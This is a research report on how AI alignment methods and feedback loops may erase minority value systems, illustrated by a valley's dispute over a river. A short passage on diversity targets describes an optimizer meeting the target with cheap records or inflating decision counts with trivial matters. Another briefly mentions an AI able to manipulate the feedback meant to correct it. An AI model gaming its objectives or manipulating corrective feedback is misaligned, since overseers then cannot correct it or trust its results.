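Suppose people rank three answers, A, B and C, to a question about what the valley owes the river. From best to worst, 40% rank them A, C, B; 35% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. A gets 65% against B and 40% against C, which average to a Borda score of 0.525. B gets 35% against each rival, so its score is 0.35. C gets 60% against A and 65% against B, so its score is 0.625.

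C therefore wins, although only the smallest group ranks it first. C is nobody's last choice, so it would be a sensible compromise if the valley had to adopt a single answer. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they mention the classic complaint that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. That complaint applies here because the belief that a river is one's ancestor is highly distinctive.

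The ranking also depends on which rivals the developer includes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven individual comparisons and blue six, so Borda picks red, even though a majority puts blue first. Without green, blue beats red by three to two, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. A community that doesn't know which answers were on the list would struggle to find out why it lost.

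### From a ranking to preference collapse

When developers then train the language model towards higher rewards, the share of each answer ideally follows a simple formula:

new share ∝ starting share × e^(strength × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", with the shares scaled to add up to 1. Strength measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards and away from its original behaviour. To show its effect, we start the three answers with equal shares and use their Borda scores as rewards.

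| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.285 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.257 | 0.045 | 0.698 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.000001 | 0.993 |

People's opinions are the same in every row. At a strength of 1, someone who asks repeatedly will hear B more than a quarter of the time. At a strength of 50, B appears about once in a million answers, although 35% of the population still ranks it first.

Using Borda scores as rewards is a simplification, since the theorem fixes only the order of the learned rewards, not the gaps between them. This simplification understates how much training favors C. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the same percentages gives gaps nearly three times as wide, and C would then have about 94% of the answers at a strength of 10.

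Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named this outcome "preference collapse". In their simplest case, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that maximizes reward with no restraint gives the first answer every time, just as maximizing the plain sum sent all the water to the value with weight 0.51.

Developers do penalize the model for moving too far from the starting model, and a lighter penalty means a greater strength in the formula. But the penalty favors answers that were already common. Because the formula multiplies by the starting share, an answer that the starting model almost never gave stays rare even if raters like it as much as its rival. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model very often gave nearly all the probability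 to one answer of the pair, while the reward model was much less lopsided. They suspect that differences in length explain some of this, since the exact wording of a longer answer is less probable. A value system that left little text behind would begin with a similar handicap. A fixed penalty also doesn't always preserve variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns training on problems with checkable solutions, proves that once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty, nearly all the probability goes to that strategy.

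Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen to make the model give answers in the proportions the reward model implies. In their experiments, the mismatch between the actual and implied proportions fell by 29% for one model and 41% for the other. The first version of the method made one model produce near-gibberish, so they had to restrict the method to plausible sentences. The models were tiny by current standards, but the reasoning doesn't depend on size.

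This repairs the collapse but doesn't fully restore the population's views. With the fitted scores from the river example, perfect matching would give C about 45% of the answers, A 34% and B 21%, while their shares of people's first choices are 25%, 40% and 35%. The model can't recover those shares from one score per answer, because the scores don't record who preferred what. Some designers keep more of that information by training several reward models and using them as a jury. Asking each person for more comparisons would also help. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one evenly split between strong, opposite convictions.

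### Lotteries that follow the majority

Another approach drops the scores and uses a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities over answers. Two such sets can be compared by repeatedly drawing one answer from each, asking the population which it prefers, and averaging the majority margins. No other set beats the maximal lottery in this comparison.

Such a lottery may need to mix answers for the same reason a rock-paper-scissors player mixes moves. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, any fixed answer loses to another. With equal margins, the only strategy that never loses on average is to choose each a third of the time. Majority preferences can form such a cycle even when every individual has a consistent ranking. In a small experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, with a cycle among three colours, training towards a maximal lottery gave each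 colour about 33%, while standard reward training settled on one.

In the river example, the maximal lottery does not protect A or B. C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, so there is no cycle and the lottery selects C every time. B would do better under ordinary reward training at a strength of 1, which left it with 28.5%.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that this pattern is general. Nash learning, a training method that aims at a maximal lottery, keeps a mixture of answers if and only if no answer beats all the others by majority. They consider this good news for minorities, because in their model such a winner becomes rare as the number of possible answers grows. With three raters, its probability roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples. But their model assumes that people's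 rankings are partly random and that every ranking is possible. In moral disagreements, people tend to form blocs, as in the river example, and public decisions usually involve a few options rather than thousands. Even in a cycle, the lottery never selects an option that loses every head-to-head vote, which excludes the ancestor's claim if both the city and the farms rank it last.

A cruder lottery, in which the AI drew one person at random each time and gave that person's favourite answer, would produce A, B and C 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under their version of this rule nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, and that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effects. But 75% of the time the valley would get A or B, each of which most people rank below C.

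### A diversity target that records can meet

A designer worried about collapse might require the AI to keep many value systems present. Whether that keeps any of them alive depends on what counts as present. The following illustration is this report's own and uses invented prices.

An optimizer has a budget of 100 units and must keep ten value systems present. Recording one costs 1 unit, which covers interviews, transcripts and a model that can answer questions about it. Keeping one alive costs 8 units, because it takes things like spring water and school hours, and other people have to give something up. If the target counts a record and a living value system equally, the optimizer buys ten records for 10 units and spends the other 90 on whatever else its objective rewards. Keeping all ten alive would cost 80 units, which is within the budget, but the target gives the optimizer no reason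 to spend the extra 70.

A bonus for living support may not be enough to fix this. Turning a record into living support takes 7 more units, so the optimizer will do it only if the bonus exceeds the points those units would add elsewhere. If a unit used for electricity adds half a point, the bonus must exceed 3.5 points. Whoever sets the bonus needs to know the value of everything the optimizer might do instead.

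A safer measure would give records no credit. The auditor's removal test from the dry springs does this if it counts how many decisions change, because ten unused records then score zero, however detailed they are. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a similar standard, under which a group making up x% of the people affected should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. Chandak and colleagues count the decisions that a person approves of. Approval is easier to observe than influence, but it is a weaker test, since people in the gorge might approve of a spring flow that the AI chose entirely for the city's anglers.

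Counting changed decisions can also mislead. An optimizer could inflate the count by letting the ancestor decide trivial matters, such as the names of pumping stations, so decisions that matter more to the people concerned must have more weight. The old charter would get a full score even though people no longer believe in the ancestor, so the measure also needs evidence that people are passing on and revising the values.

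A strict measure is also harsh when money is short. With 50 units, the optimizer could support six value systems for 48 and spend the other 2 on records of two more, leaving nothing for the last two. A designer who wants records as insurance should pay for them from a separate budget, where they can't count towards the target.

### Weights for values with no common scale

All of these calculations began with numbers that somebody supplied. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that there are no correct numbers to supply. If Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, he reasons, any function that scores every outcome must misrepresent them. The objection applies to logarithms as well as the plain sum, because both require the 0.9 and the 0.1.

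Engineers often reply that an AI can leave some options unranked. It can keep a list, called a Pareto frontier, of every option that no alternative beats on one value without doing worse on another. Spizzirri accepts that this represents plural values better than a single score does, but he thinks it only delays the problem. The river AI still has to open the gates by some amount. To choose from the list, it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, and asking becomes impractical when there are many decisions.

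This is a good argument against a designer who claims to have found the right weights, but it doesn't apply only to optimizers. A judge or a council of elders would also have to pick one flow of water, and if the lack of a common scale made that choice illegitimate for an optimizer, it would be illegitimate for them too. An economist could study a council's decisions over twenty droughts and, if they were reasonably consistent, work out the weights they implied, even if the council had never compared ancestors with crops on a common scale.

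Spizzirri concedes much of this. He writes that every human mind and every system of government works through specifications of some kind. He thinks the problem is closure, the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs. On that view, the river AI goes wrong when it keeps applying a weight that the people of the gorge have reconsidered, as it did with the clinic. He doubts that regular retraining is enough, because it replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". That seems too strict, since people can govern themselves quite well under a constitution that stays fixed between amendments, if they can amend it when they need to. Spizzirri leaves open whether a specification that never closes is possible.

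The objection still holds for how widely a single choice applies. A council can settle this year's drought without deciding how to weigh ancestors against crops next year, or on anyone else's river. Councils in twenty valleys would probably strike different balances, and a value that lost in one valley might win in another. A single objective with one set of weights applies the same balance in every valley. A designer could give the AI a separate set of weights from each valley, but then the people in each valley would be choosing the balance.

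## Models of how minority languages and beliefs decline over time

People in a valley can balance only the values that somebody there still holds. If the children of the gorge grow up seeing the river as people in the city do, the weights the valley gives its values will change, and an AI that follows those weights faithfully will stop leaving water in the riverbed. Whether a minority value system keeps its initial influence therefore depends partly on how people adopt or leave it. Censuses rarely record such values, but some have counted the speakers of minority languages for generations, and researchers have built simple models of how those languages decline.

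### How a language loses speakers

In *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), Abrams and Strogatz describe two languages, X and Y, that compete for speakers in a population of constant size. Everyone speaks exactly one of the languages and is in contact with everyone else. If x is the share of people who speak X, that share changes at the rate

dx/dt = c(1 − x)x^a s − cx(1 − x)^a (1 − s)

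The part before the minus sign represents people switching to X, and the part after it represents people leaving X. A language attracts more people when it has more speakers and higher status, written s. Status, which later authors often call prestige, stands for the social and economic opportunities a language gives its speakers. The two languages' statuses add up to 1, so s is 0.5 when they are equal. The constant c sets the pace of change.

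The exponent a determines how strongly a language's attractiveness depends on its number of speakers. A language with half as many speakers is half as attractive if a is 1, and less than half as attractive if a is above 1. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found that a averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

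Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 speak X and the rest speak Y, the languages have equal prestige (a status of 0.5 each), and c is 1. Each speaker of Y then has a 0.5 × 0.3^1.31, or about 10.3%, chance of switching to X, and about 72 of the 700 do. Using 0.7 in place of 0.3 gives each speaker of X a 31.3% chance of switching to Y, and about 94 do. X now has 278 speakers, and it loses another 23 in the next step. The table shows the first step for three exponents.

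| Exponent a | Join X | Leave X | Speakers of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 151 | 117 | 334 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 300 |
| 1.31 | 72 | 94 | 278 |

Higher status can make up for small numbers. With the exponent at 1.31, X would hold steady at 300 speakers if its status were about 0.565. But this balance is unstable, and the only stable outcomes are that everyone speaks X or everyone speaks Y. If X falls to 290 speakers, it becomes slightly less attractive and keeps shrinking until nobody speaks it. If it rises to 310, it grows until nobody speaks Y.

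High status can't save a language that has almost no speakers left. According to the stability analysis in *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010), a language close to zero shrinks at a rate of 1 − s, where s is its status, because it has too few speakers to attract newcomers. Even with a status of 0.9, it would lose about a tenth of its speakers at each step. If the gorge's belief in the ancestor behaved like a language, it would need a status of about 0.83 to keep its 2,000 holders among the valley's 342,000 people.

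The evidence for the exponent is weaker than the figure of 1.31 suggests. Abrams and Strogatz used data on endangered languages, so they were likely to find decline. They estimated four quantities for each region, in some cases from a single census, using speakers' ages in place of historical data. For Quechua in Peru, they reconstructed the past from the fraction of Catholic masses offered in the language. The exponent also varied between regions. If its values followed a bell curve, about one region in ten would have a value below 1. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) cites a later analysis showing that, below 1, both languages survive whatever their prestige.

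Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but argued that the two groups in them had generally lived as separate monolingual societies and had only recently begun to mix. On this account, a country that looks stably bilingual today may be in the early stages of losing one of its languages.

### What can make coexistence stable

The model has no bilingual people, so it poorly describes Galicia in north-western Spain, where most people speak both Galician and Castilian Spanish. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) adds bilingual speakers. When people take up the other language, a fraction k keep their old one and become bilingual, while the rest drop it. k is higher when the languages are more alike, because it is easier to keep both. Mira and Paredes found numerically that above some minimum k, a bilingual group survives and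 keeps the weaker language alive.

Their fit to Galician data gave a status of 0.26, an exponent of 1.5 and a k, the similarity between the two languages, of 0.80. At that status, their equations allow both languages to last only if k is above about 0.86, so the fitted model would eventually lose Galician. But they used data only from before 1978, when political support began to raise Galician's status. If its status rose to 0.35, the minimum k would fall to about 0.79, just below the fitted value, and Galician could survive, mainly among people who also speak Castilian.

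A policy that raises a minority language's status by a fixed amount only moves the tipping point. For two languages to coexist stably, support for the minority language has to grow as its number of speakers falls. With an exponent of 1.31, a language at 30% needs a status above 0.565 to recover, but at 20% it needs more than 0.606, and at 10% more than 0.664. Abrams and Strogatz report that both languages can last once they add this kind of feedback to their model, and they cite Quebec as evidence that education, advertising and law can slow a decline. A ministry that closes minority-language schools when enrolment drops is instead reducing support as the language declines.

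*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes a version of the model by Minett and Wang that includes bilinguals and treats learning between adults separately from children's learning from adults. In this version, one language still dies unless somebody intervenes when the number of its speakers falls below a threshold. In another version, Pinasco and Romanelli let each community's population grow or shrink by itself, and found that both languages could then last in the same region.

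Separation also helps. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) concludes that, with the fitted exponent, minority languages will probably disappear unless they stay out of the competition. But *Agent Based Models of Language Competition* (2010) finds that coexistence is harder when everyone is connected to only a few others, so having few contacts isn't enough. A scattered minority may be worse off than one whose members live close together.

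Beliefs may not behave like languages. A language is useful mainly because other people speak it, whereas a grandmother can greet the river alone. But if James was right about the influence of people's social circles, a belief could also attract more people as it spreads. The girl in the gorge who is drawn to both her grandmother's account and the hydrologist's is something like a bilingual. Judging by the model, people like her may matter more to the survival of her grandmother's belief than the purists do.

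A more basic difficulty is that the model represents a whole language by one number. Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that culture consists of interdependent beliefs, practices and objects, so a change in one can spread to the others. Belief in the ancestor might hold steady for decades while the spring ceremonies, the fishing rules and the genealogy weaken, and then collapse within a few years. A smooth curve fitted to the number of believers would miss this.

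### An AI that learns from the people it teaches

Languages gain or lose speakers as people choose whom to talk to and what to teach their children. An AI adds another way for languages and beliefs to spread, because millions of people may consult the same system while it learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this loop could make one set of beliefs dominant and very hard to change, a state the paper calls lock-in.

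The model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity, such as a river's average flow. In each round, each person combines their own noisy measurement with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines what people tell it and broadcasts the result. People don't talk to each other. The people and the AI each treat what they hear from the other as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they reported earlier, so they count some evidence twice.

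Two numbers, λ1 and λ2, represent how much the AI and people trust each other. The AI multiplies the confidence each person expresses by λ1, and people multiply the AI's confidence by λ2. A value of 1 means accepting the other side's confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

Now suppose that everyone becomes more confident by one unit. The AI adds λ1 for each person, so its confidence rises by (N − 1)λ1. Each person then adds λ2 times that amount, or (N − 1)λ1λ2, without any new evidence. Every further trip around the loop multiplies the added confidence by the same factor. The threshold is (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1. Below it, the added confidence shrinks each round, measurements keep accumulating, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above it, the added confidence grows exponentially, while measurements add only a fixed amount per round. New evidence soon has almost no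 weight, and the estimates stop changing before the early errors are corrected.

With 101 agents, 100 of them people, the threshold is reached when both fractions are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After ten trips, an echo grows to nearly seven times its original size if both fractions are 0.11 (a product of 1.21), and shrinks to about an eighth if both are 0.09 (a product of 0.81). Qiu and colleagues simulated products of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with 15 runs each, and every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

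In a version of the theorem where trust varies from person to person, the outcome depends on the sum of λ1λ2 over all the people. A few sceptics can't stop the loop if the others trust the AI enough. Sceptics who give the AI any weight at all also end up wrong, because its claimed confidence keeps growing until even a small fraction of it outweighs their own measurements.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since 100 people and an AI can discount each other almost tenfold and still lock in. But this depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged instead, giving each person a weight of 0.01, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

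The theorem is also about false beliefs about a quantity that has a true value, whereas no instrument measures what the gorge owes its ancestor. In the model, two views never last together. Below the threshold everyone converges on the truth, and above it they share an error. The model shows how an AI could make an early majority view very hard to dislodge, but a society that avoided lock-in in this model would still end up with a single view.

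### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small 2025 language model, to see how the loop affects opinions expressed in words. They took starting opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read the group's opinions. The simulated people then consulted it and updated their own. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

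On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The group started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions probably encouraged this. They described the authority as an expert, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance rather than call the question complex. The authority had to choose one existing belief as its own, so it could not report that the group was divided. Also, 100 copies of one model have more in common than 100 people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which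 AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models. It covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. The team extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, from general topics down to specific ones. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random usually lay on distant branches. For the main analysis, they kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

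The researchers expected diversity to fall over time, but the results were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, while the diversity of all concepts fell for both. The researchers suggest that diversity may rise when people discover more uses for a chatbot. In a separate comparison, diversity tended to fall as heavy users used the system more and to rise as light users did, perhaps because light users who found it unhelpful had stopped using it.

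Qiu and colleagues also expected the trend in diversity to turn downwards whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, because newer versions had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly agreed, though on one of them diversity turned upwards after the last GPT-3.5 switch. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six versions of this analysis pointed towards less diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

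This kind of timing is weak evidence of cause. A new version may differ from the old one in style, length or refusals, and any of these differences could change what people ask about, even if the developer had learned nothing from users. Qiu and colleagues also did not show that the new versions had absorbed views the old ones had spread. They describe the evidence as early-stage and call for randomized experiments.

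Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with data from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat greatly over-represents skilled, frequent users and contains many automated requests. In the Copilot data, overall behavior changed mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones, while individuals changed little. A falling trend across all of WildChat could therefore reflect a change in who was using the site, so the weaker results for individual users are more relevant.

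Habit could also narrow what people write. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests and found that most settled into a few patterns within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. This shows that a new model can loosen habits as well as narrow them. It doesn't refute the lock-in result, because Zhu and colleagues measured phrasing rather than moral or political concepts, and these users had chosen to change models.

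### Rival models from 2026

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the full loop, in which AI makes people's output more alike and that output then trains the AI, as still unstudied, but researchers have proposed other models of it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the river case because its model includes a minority. People belong to a larger or a smaller group and listen mostly to their own. One AI learns from a weighted mixture of both groups' beliefs and gives everyone the same answer. Everybody eventually agrees, and the model measures how close their shared belief is to the average of all the information they started with.

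In this model, if the AI is retrained faster than a certain threshold, almost no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across a range of plausible societies. Some choices do when retraining is slower. When the majority is twice as large as the minority, the AI makes outcomes worse if the majority has more than 80% of the training weight. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the two groups are moderately separated.

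Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with two local ones, each trained on the community that knows most about its topic. The local AIs improve learning on both topics, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one. The result depends heavily on the assumption that each community knows its own topic best and relies most on its local AI. That assumption seems reasonable for the state of the gorge's riverbed, but less so for a dispute about how much the city owes the gorge.

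Other models differ on how far diversity falls. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold in reliance on AI, beyond which people's abilities and the quality of their data decline and the system settles into low diversity. This framework is conceptual and has not been fitted to data. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), by contrast, 100 simulated writers became more alike at first and then stopped converging. Retraining the shared model on their writing made diversity fall faster and further, while the strongest personalization tripled the remaining diversity, from 0.057 to 0.171.

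### What would keep a minority going

The models of language decline and the lock-in model recommend different things. A declining language does better when its prestige rises as its speakers become fewer, when speakers can take up the majority's ways without giving up their own, and when action comes before too few speakers are left. None of this requires the minority to be right. In the gorge, it might mean paying people who know the river's genealogy to teach it, or letting a hydrologist greet the water without embarrassment.

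In the lock-in model, the remedy is to stop counting the same evidence twice. An AI could keep track of what it had already told people and discount their agreement, or people could give less weight to its confidence. People could also keep returning to their own measurements, which remain sound even when the combined estimates are wrong. These steps would protect a minority that had noticed something true about the river, but they wouldn't necessarily preserve a way of life, because in this model better evidence makes everyone agree.

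In both kinds of model, some separation helps minorities survive. Languages last longer when their speakers have a place of their own, and the lock-in threshold is harder to reach when fewer people share an AI. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalization would help, since it might replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their own formula is more encouraging, because lock-in with a single user requires λ1λ2 to exceed 1, which means the user and the AI would together have to give each other's confidence more than full weight. A personal AI that learned very heavily from its user might still reach that point, but different users would be locked into different errors, so some variety between people would remain.

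A single system could in principle support the gorge's belief in the same way that stabilizes a minority language, by raising the belief's status whenever the share of people who held it fell. The system would need to know how many people still held the belief. If it learned this from people it had been advising for years, it would partly be measuring its own influence on them, and it might increase its support too late or withdraw it too soon.

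## The case for and against leaving the task to one system

An AI that shapes people's beliefs and then measures those beliefs has no independent way to check its measurements. That is one reason to divide the work among many systems accountable to many communities. The argument for a single system is that a small community with powerful neighbours needs a protector more powerful than those neighbours.

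### Many local norms

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, argue for dividing the work. They argue that much thinking about AI alignment rests on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". They compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

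In the case of the gorge, if everyone would eventually converge, losing the last believers in the ancestor might do little harm in the long run, because other people would work out whatever the believers had right. Otherwise, the loss could be permanent.

Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. The patches are communities, and the stitches are the conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise that hold people together without requiring them to share values. For example, someone who loses a lawsuit may obey the ruling because she accepts the court's authority, because the arrangement benefits her overall, because the police would make her, or out of habit.

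They also use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick morality, a community's own detailed ideas of duty, honour or piety, and thin principles, such as avoiding harm, that are supposed to apply everywhere. They argue that people can't reliably tell their thick rules from their thin ones, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. An engineer who wrote a short list of neutral principles for an AI would therefore probably include some of her own community's customs without noticing.

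On this account, AI developers should give systems much more information about the setting they work in, let communities shape the norms of the AI they use, keep updating systems as norms change, and divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. One base model could still underlie all these systems, as long as others could adapt it to their own settings.

Leibo and colleagues add that a single system serving every setting would have to be bland, because it couldn't tell whether it was in a library or a casino and would have to behave acceptably in the stricter one. But this objection applies only to a system that lacks information about its setting, and meeting their own first demand would supply that information. Their argument about power is stronger. They think the main danger, whatever an AI's motives, is that any one entity or close coalition becomes strong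 enough to destabilize everyone else.

Their quilt also involves central authority. The base model's provider would keep basic safety rules, and communities could customize only within wider social limits. One of their examples of a stitch is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation, where a central power overrode local norms by force. They also consider an AI powerful enough to manipulate the feedback meant to correct it. They propose designing decentralized feedback that grows stronger under attack, but this is more a goal than a method.

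In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues tried to measure what people gain from having several agreements instead of one. They used data from 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy. Their method links only people whose values are close enough, and each linked group then settles on its own shared values. With a moderate tolerance for differences, it produced eight groups, and people's values generally fitted their group's agreement better than they fitted a single agreement for everyone. One group's favourite policy, supplying sustainable energy to the whole country, came last in another.

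Some of this gain is automatic, because smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy. The strictest tolerance produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas. That may work for solar panels, but the farms and the gorge share a river, so a water policy for one would affect the other.

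### Whether better reasoning would bring people together

Leibo and colleagues point out that deep disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. This suggests that a designer shouldn't count on people agreeing soon, though it can't refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that nobody has ever experienced.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people's values would converge even under good conditions. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, or AI far more capable than people. The paper argues that people today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any goal. Technology will increasingly let people pursue their final goals directly, and those may be very different. A life designed for maximum pleasure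 might contain hardly any of the projects that a life designed around satisfying preferences would need. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may not be after 100 miles.

Forethought then considers whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct ethics may strike most people as alien, and they might not act on it even if they learned it. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximize happiness would have to agree on exactly which experiences were best.

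Forethought takes the idea of a correct ethics seriously but, like Leibo and colleagues, expects disagreement to last. Leibo and colleagues respond by setting aside the search for a correct ethics and asking how people can live together. Forethought instead asks how the people who are right could still get some of what they want.

### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many people, or "powerholders", should share control after a rapid advance in AI, in a scenario where they divide up the resources of space. The estimate assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do, and that the correct ethics is linear, meaning that twice the resources can do twice as much good.

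The first model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" devote most of their resources to the correct values. Rivals want the same distant galaxies as the bodhisattvas, but for an incompatible purpose. Everyone else is easygoing and cares mainly about our own galaxy. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the world achieves B/(B + R) of the possible value, or nothing if there are no bodhisattvas.

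Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With N powerholders, the expected value is half the probability that at least one of them is either a bodhisattva or a rival:

½ × (1 − 0.9998^N)

This comes to about 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000. Adding more after that makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't improve the average. Forethought doesn't know how rare bodhisattvas are, so it multiplies guesses about what share of people have enough commitment, a sound way of reflecting and the right starting intuitions. The resulting estimates range from one in four to one in a million. When the results are averaged over that range, adding powerholders keeps helping until there are roughly a million.

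The second model concerns things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets 1 point from a unit spent on their own projects and 0.001 points from a unit spent on a shared good. No one acting alone would spend a unit on the shared good. But if 1,000 people agree to contribute a unit each, everyone receives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 point and breaks even, and with more people everyone gains. Forethought guesses that the value of shared goods ranges from 1 point down to a millionth of a point, which again gives a ceiling of about a million people. The model assumes that that many people could make and keep a deal.

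The third model is about how powerholders influence each other's thinking. A lone dictator may hear only flattery. Forethought thinks ten to a hundred powerholders would provide most of the benefit of honest disagreement, but expects rare value systems to justify having up to about 10,000.

The fourth model covers a risk of diversity, because a larger group of powerholders is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing to ruin everything. Forethought guesses that destroyers make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people. When it includes them in the first model, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good. This risk matters only if one person could cause such destruction alone, which Forethought considers unlikely.

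Together, the models suggest that 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders would be best. Forethought warns that this result depends heavily on guesses it made, and it suspects that the best number is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. The models are a reasonable basis for opposing a coup by a dozen people with similar backgrounds, but they are much less useful for choosing between giving power to a million people and giving it to everyone.

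Even a million powerholders would give the gorge little security. If 10,000 powerholders were a random sample of eight billion people, the chance of including anyone from a settlement of 2,000 would be about 0.25%. With a million, it would be about 22%. Forethought asks how well the future goes overall, and by that measure it could go almost perfectly after everyone had forgotten the ancestor.

### Champions and superreflectors

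Forethought's third model includes "champions", powerholders who hold a rare value system and have the means to develop it. A champion might use AI to work out the strongest form of those values and then try to persuade other powerholders. People without power could argue for rare values too, but they might lack access to the best AI, depend on the goodwill of those who had it, or be ignored.

A superreflector is a powerholder who tells an AI to build the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones. She is looking for ideas that she or other powerholders would accept on reflection. Forethought expects superreflectors to provide everything that champions of rare values would, and more. It guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would be a superreflector, so it thinks having more than 10,000 powerholders would add little benefit from superreflectors.

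If Forethought is right, one curious person with a good archive and a powerful AI could replace a living tradition as a source of moral ideas. This is the strongest argument that simulation could replace holders, and the three-part test shows how far it applies.

The AI does not pass the value system on, because nobody raises a child by the arguments it produces on request. If the superreflector finds the case for the ancestor convincing, she may come to believe that people can wrong a river. She would then hold one idea from the gorge, probably without the genealogy, the greeting or the fishing rules.

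It is less clear whether the AI could revise the belief as the community would. It could write revisions faster than the people of the gorge ever did, including one in which the ancestor refuses water to the clinic and another in which it gives the water gladly. It could also predict which version the community would have chosen. But if the community no longer existed, nobody could show that the prediction was wrong, and there would be no later generation to change its mind.

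The simulated value system could have active influence, but only by persuading the superreflector, who might then release more water. A champion who loses the argument still controls her own resources and can trade some of them for a spring flow. For a belief as unfamiliar as the gorge's, this is probably the most important difference between the simulation and the champion.

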